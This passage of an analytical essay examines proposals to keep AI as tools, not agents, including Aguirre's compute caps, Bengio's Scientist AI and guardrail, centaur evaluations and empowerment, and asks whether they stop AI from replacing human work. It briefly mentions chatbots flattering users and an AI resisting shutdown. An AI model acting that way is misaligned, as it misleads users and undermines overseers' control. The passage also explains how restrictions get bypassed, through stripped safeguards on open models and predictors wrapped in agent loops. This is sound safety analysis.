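Anyone with access to enough services could also use them to build a general agent. Drexler concedes that there is no sharp line between safe services and dangerous agents, and he thinks people will probably build AGI unless someone prevents it. Since he wrote, developers have instead built general models, and a single leading model now translates, writes software and gives advice. A company that wants a narrow service therefore usually restricts a general model with instructions and permissions. Removing those restrictions is much easier than adding an ability the model lacks.

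### Leaving out autonomy, generality or intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a more direct restriction. He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. People are effective because they combine all three, and he thinks the same combination would let machines replace them wholesale. He would therefore bar systems with all three and build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of them or comes with strong guarantees of human control.

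The first two columns of this table follow his examples. The third adds work that each kind of system could still take over.

| What the system lacks | Example | Work it could still take over |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | A self-driving car | Driving taxis and lorries |
| Autonomy | A highly capable system that only answers questions | Advising, tutoring and diagnosis |
| High intelligence | A trustworthy but limited personal assistant | Booking, filing and other routine office work |

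AI that can't do every task can still replace people in particular jobs, as a self-driving car can replace a taxi driver. Aguirre acknowledges this in *Engineering the future*, the chapter on Tool AI in Keep the Future Human. He expects AI agents to replace far fewer jobs wholesale without AGI, but still thinks "huge labor displacement" is probable over a period of years. He suggests a universal basic income or a share of assets for everyone, and a cultural shift towards valuing work that is harder to automate.

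He would enforce the restriction partly through liability. Companies that built or ran a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove they had been careless. They could escape this strict liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. A self-driving car, for example, would face only the rules that already apply to it.

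Aguirre would also limit computing power. In March 2025 he proposed initial caps of 10²⁷ operations on the total computing that goes into a model's output, more than any model had used by then, and 10²⁰ operations per second on the speed at which a system runs. By his rough estimates, a model needs about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to process text as fast as a person does, so one system under the speed cap could keep up with 10,000 to 100,000 people. The cap is much tighter for hard reasoning. OpenAI's o3 model needed roughly 10²⁰ operations per second to solve a set of puzzles at human speed, so the cap would have held it to the pace of about one person. But a company could run many such systems side by side.

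More efficient software would weaken the caps. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in five years. He accepts that governments might have to lower the caps, or eventually regulate AI by its capabilities and risks instead of by how much computing it uses.

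Competitors would have a reason to break the rules, and Aguirre thinks the United States and China would both have to decide against building superintelligence before an agreement could work. Enforcement might be easier than it sounds, because very few companies supply advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Only ASML makes the machines that print their circuits, and TSMC manufactures most of the chips. Governments could require chips that stop running a model unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence.

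A harder problem is that the three properties are difficult to separate. Aguirre admits in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be bad at planning ahead, or building question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. Either restriction would make the system less useful, so a competitor could win customers by leaving it out.

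### An AI that predicts but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build an AI that understands the world without trying to change it. He and his colleagues call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by answering questions with probabilities.

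One part of the system proposes theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. The system gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well, but it averages the predictions of all the plausible theories instead of using only the best one. Suppose a theory with a weight of 60% implies a 1% chance that a new drug will harm a patient, and another with a weight of 40% implies a 50% chance. The system would estimate the risk at 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 50% = 20.6%, whereas using only the likelier theory would give 1%.

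Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop this design. The Canadian and German governments are supporting it with 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

In July 2026 the project produced a mathematical argument that such a system would be safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two main differences from the way companies train chatbots. First, the system would treat most text as evidence that somebody said something, not that it is true. If it read a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off, it should learn that people write such stories, without acquiring the robot's wish. Second, developers would never reward the system for what happens after it answers, so its training would not encourage it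 to flatter users, as training on users' approval can do with chatbots.

The main result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training could multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards those errors. But their argument depends on assumptions about how training works, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test them.

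If the argument holds, Scientist AI wouldn't take control from people to pursue its own aims, but it could still take over much of their work. Bengio and colleagues hope it will speed up research by generating hypotheses and helping to design experiments, which may be the work many scientists would least like to lose. The people left in the laboratory might mostly carry out experiments the AI had designed, until robots could do that too.

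A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and using other software to carry out the answers, as the 2025 paper describes. The 2026 paper's argument does not cover the safety of such combinations, and LawZero itself is now researching how to extend the predictor into agents.

LawZero's main safeguard is a guardrail. Before the system gives an answer or another AI acts, the predictor estimates the risk of harm and blocks the answer or action if that risk is too high. This might well stop someone from designing a biological weapon, but it wouldn't stop a company from replacing its bookkeepers unless someone had decided to count that as a harm.

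### Training AI to leave people more capable

Another approach keeps all of AI's abilities and changes what developers try to improve. Most benchmarks test AI by itself. In *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose "centaur evaluations", which test a person and an AI working together. If one system scores 90 alone and 91 with a person, while another scores 70 alone and 94 with a person, the first ranks higher on an ordinary benchmark but the second ranks higher on a centaur evaluation.

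Joint tests encourage developers to build good partners only while people can still improve the result. An AI that scored 99 alone would also win the joint test, even if its human partner only watched. A test meant to protect people's abilities would have to measure what they can do later without the AI. In the Turkish mathematics experiment, only such a test showed that students who used ordinary ChatGPT had learned less.

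In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) want developers to judge AI agents by what people understand, decide and do over time, as well as by the tasks the agents complete. They give the example of an elderly person who misses a dose of medicine. A software agent can send another reminder and a robot can bring the pills, but neither finds out whether the person forgot, was confused, had side effects or refused.

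Ding and colleagues propose an agent that remembers events in a person's life, predicts how that person would respond to different kinds of help, and offers help in proportion to need. The person could correct the agent's memory and refuse its help. The agent might do routine tasks alone if mistakes were easy to reverse, but it would explain more and ask for consent in matters such as health, learning and emotional support.

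This is a research agenda, and an agent that supported someone this well could still replace part of what their family does, because it would have to observe them continuously. It might learn why an old man had stopped taking his pills, when previously only his daughter would have known. Even if the agent made him more independent, it would have taken over part of her role.

Some researchers try to turn the goal of leaving people more capable into a number that a computer can maximise. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions can influence what happens to them next. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about.

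A woman in a wheelchair who can reach eight rooms in a building has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A robot that opens the doors to eight more rooms raises it to 4 bits. A robot that guesses which room she wants and takes her there without asking reduces it to log₂ 1 = 0, even if it guesses correctly. An assistant trained to maximise her empowerment would therefore have a reason to leave the choice to her.

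But the measure counts outcomes regardless of whether they matter to her. The effect also depends on whose empowerment the AI maximises. A factory owner whose workers can refuse orders would have more options if obedient machines replaced them. An AI that maximised the owner's empowerment could therefore help take away the workers' jobs and their influence over the factory.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, also leaves room for AI to replace people. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, models would have to accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and wants a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code could keep a model from defying its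 users, but a model could follow all these rules and still replace employees if their manager told it to do their work.

Users can get around this approach by using a different AI. A student who wants an answer instead of a hint can open another chatbot. A company that wants fewer explanations can switch to an AI that just does the job, or retrain an open model. Training AI to leave people more capable therefore works best when users want to become more capable, or when a school or hospital chooses the system for them.

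### How answers become actions

There is a general objection to leaving goals or autonomy out of a model, which is that someone else can add them from outside. It has four steps:

1. A system that can answer hard questions about the world can also answer "What should be done next to reach this goal?"
2. A short program can ask this question and pass the answer to something that acts, such as a web browser, a robot or a person paid to follow instructions.
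3. The program can then tell the system what happened and ask again.
4. If the program keeps doing this, it and the system together pursue the goal through many steps. They form an AI agent, although the system itself has only answered questions.

For example, the program could use the system to prepare a client's annual accounts. The program prompts the system for the next step, and the system responds that the bank statement for March is missing. The program emails the client for it. When the statement arrives, the program prompts the system again, and the system responds that it should record the payments. This continues until the accounts are finished. The goal is in the program's instructions, so nobody has had to retrain the system or give it a goal.

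The problem would remain even if Scientist AI refused to answer questions about what to do. The program could write three emails and ask how likely each is to get the statement by Friday. If the answers were 30%, 55% and 80%, the program would send the third. Scientist AI is supposed to be good at predicting the consequences of actions, so it would be well suited to this use.

The objection is weaker against narrow systems. A program that only plays the board game Go can't close anyone's accounts, even if another program sends it the request. But a company could connect many narrow services until they covered the whole job, which is how Drexler expects broad abilities to develop.

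A provider that keeps a model on its own computers can make it harder for others to run it in a loop. The provider can look for automated questions and block them, charge for every answer or limit how fast the model responds. These measures don't work once other people have their own copy. Aguirre warns that users can usually strip the safeguards from open models, so a restriction would have to apply before a developer releases the model.

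### Would agents outcompete tools?

The loop shows that people can turn a tool into an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that they will, because agents are better. A person has to read a tool's answer and act on it, which takes time and money. Agents should also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem, whereas a tool can use only what people give it. A company that built only tools could therefore fall behind even at answering questions.

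Branwen's prediction has held up well so far. The leading companies now sell agents, and even LawZero is working on them. On the point about learning, Bengio and colleagues think a predictor could work out which experiment would be most informative without having goals, and people could then run it. This would recover some of an agent's advantage, but research would still go only as fast as people could run the experiments.

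Drexler disagrees with Branwen less than he seems to. The AI services he describes include agents that carry out limited tasks, and he doubts only that a single agent with open-ended goals would add much. This distinction hardly matters to an employee, because an agent limited to bookkeeping is enough to replace a bookkeeper.

Companies would save a lot by removing people from routine approvals, but almost nothing by removing them from rare, important decisions. Suppose an AI processes an invoice for 10 cents, and an employee who earns $30 an hour takes a minute to approve it. Her minute costs 50 cents, so the invoice costs six times as much to process. If she spends an eight-hour day reviewing plans for a $10 million factory, her time adds only $240, or 0.0024%, to the cost.

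Companies also have a reason to keep people if agents are unreliable. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, it will finish a 20-step job without an error only about 36% of the time. A person who checks each step may be worth her wages. At 99.9% per step, the agent succeeds about 98% of the time, and she rarely finds a mistake.

The law could keep people involved even if agents were cheap and made almost no mistakes. Strict liability might discourage a company from selling an agent that could do everything, and a licensing rule could require a human signature on every set of accounts. But a firm abroad might sell the same work without the signature. Legal limits are most likely to survive where the work has to happen locally, as in a hospital or a court, or where governments agree on common rules.

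### Replacing people by answering questions

Some roles consist mostly of talking. A financial adviser explains the options, a tutor explains fractions, and a close friend listens and says what she thinks. An AI can take their place just by answering when someone asks, without running in a loop, controlling a robot or having any autonomy.

In these cases, the user is the one who acts. A woman who asks whether to forgive her sister, follows the answer and comes back for further instructions plays the same role as the program in the bookkeeping example. The AI has taken over her decision, even though it has no goals and no means to act. Designs that remove autonomy therefore protect relationships and personal judgement the least, even if they protect some jobs and make AI easier to control.

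Scientist AI might be somewhat less likely than today's chatbots to replace people. It would have no reason to flatter anyone, and someone who is heartbroken may not find much companionship in a system that responds with calibrated probabilities. But its honesty would also make it a better adviser, so people would have more reason to consult it instead of a colleague or a doctor. The company that ran it could also easily give it a warmer voice.

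Aguirre suggests AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first. These would be better than assistants designed to keep people talking. They might remind someone to call their mother, or decline to write an apology that the person ought to write themselves. But users' interests are not always clear, and a design that ruled out companionship could hurt people who have little other company.

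### Does intelligence have to mean replacement?

The belief that highly capable AI must replace people combines three claims with very different evidence behind them: that intelligence brings the ability to replace people, that companies will use this ability, and that nobody can limit its use.

The first claim is largely right for tasks. If a system understands a job well enough to tell a person how to do each part, a program can usually pass the same instructions to software, and eventually to a robot. None of the four designs prevents this without giving up much of what makes AI useful. A narrow system that is extremely intelligent in one field and can do nothing else can still replace the people who work in that field. The claim is weaker for roles such as friend or judge, which take more than intelligence to fill. People could still lose these roles if others accepted something different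 in their place.

The second claim describes a strong tendency with exceptions. Employers often have good reasons to automate, including some that have little to do with efficiency. But cost, the law and customers' preferences can keep people in work that machines can do, and national employment has held up so far. The obstacles to automation vary widely between occupations, and those that depend on cost or machines' mistakes will probably shrink.

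The third claim has the least support. Societies already restrict who may prescribe medicine, fly a passenger plane or sentence someone to prison, even if someone else would do it for less. The argument that AI is different relies on competition between companies and countries, which is a serious obstacle to agreement but does not prove it impossible. Limits would be hardest to enforce on private conversations with a chatbot, and on work that anyone can do on a computer and sell across borders. Enforcement would also get harder as powerful models needed less computing power.

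Design can make such limits easier to enforce, but it can't replace them. Bengio and colleagues want to keep the predictor separate from the program that acts on its answers, so that people can inspect that program. A regulator could then require a hospital's program to stop before each change of treatment, wait for a doctor's decision and record who made it. If a single model contained both the goals and the ability to act, the regulator would find it much harder to locate the point where a person was supposed to decide.
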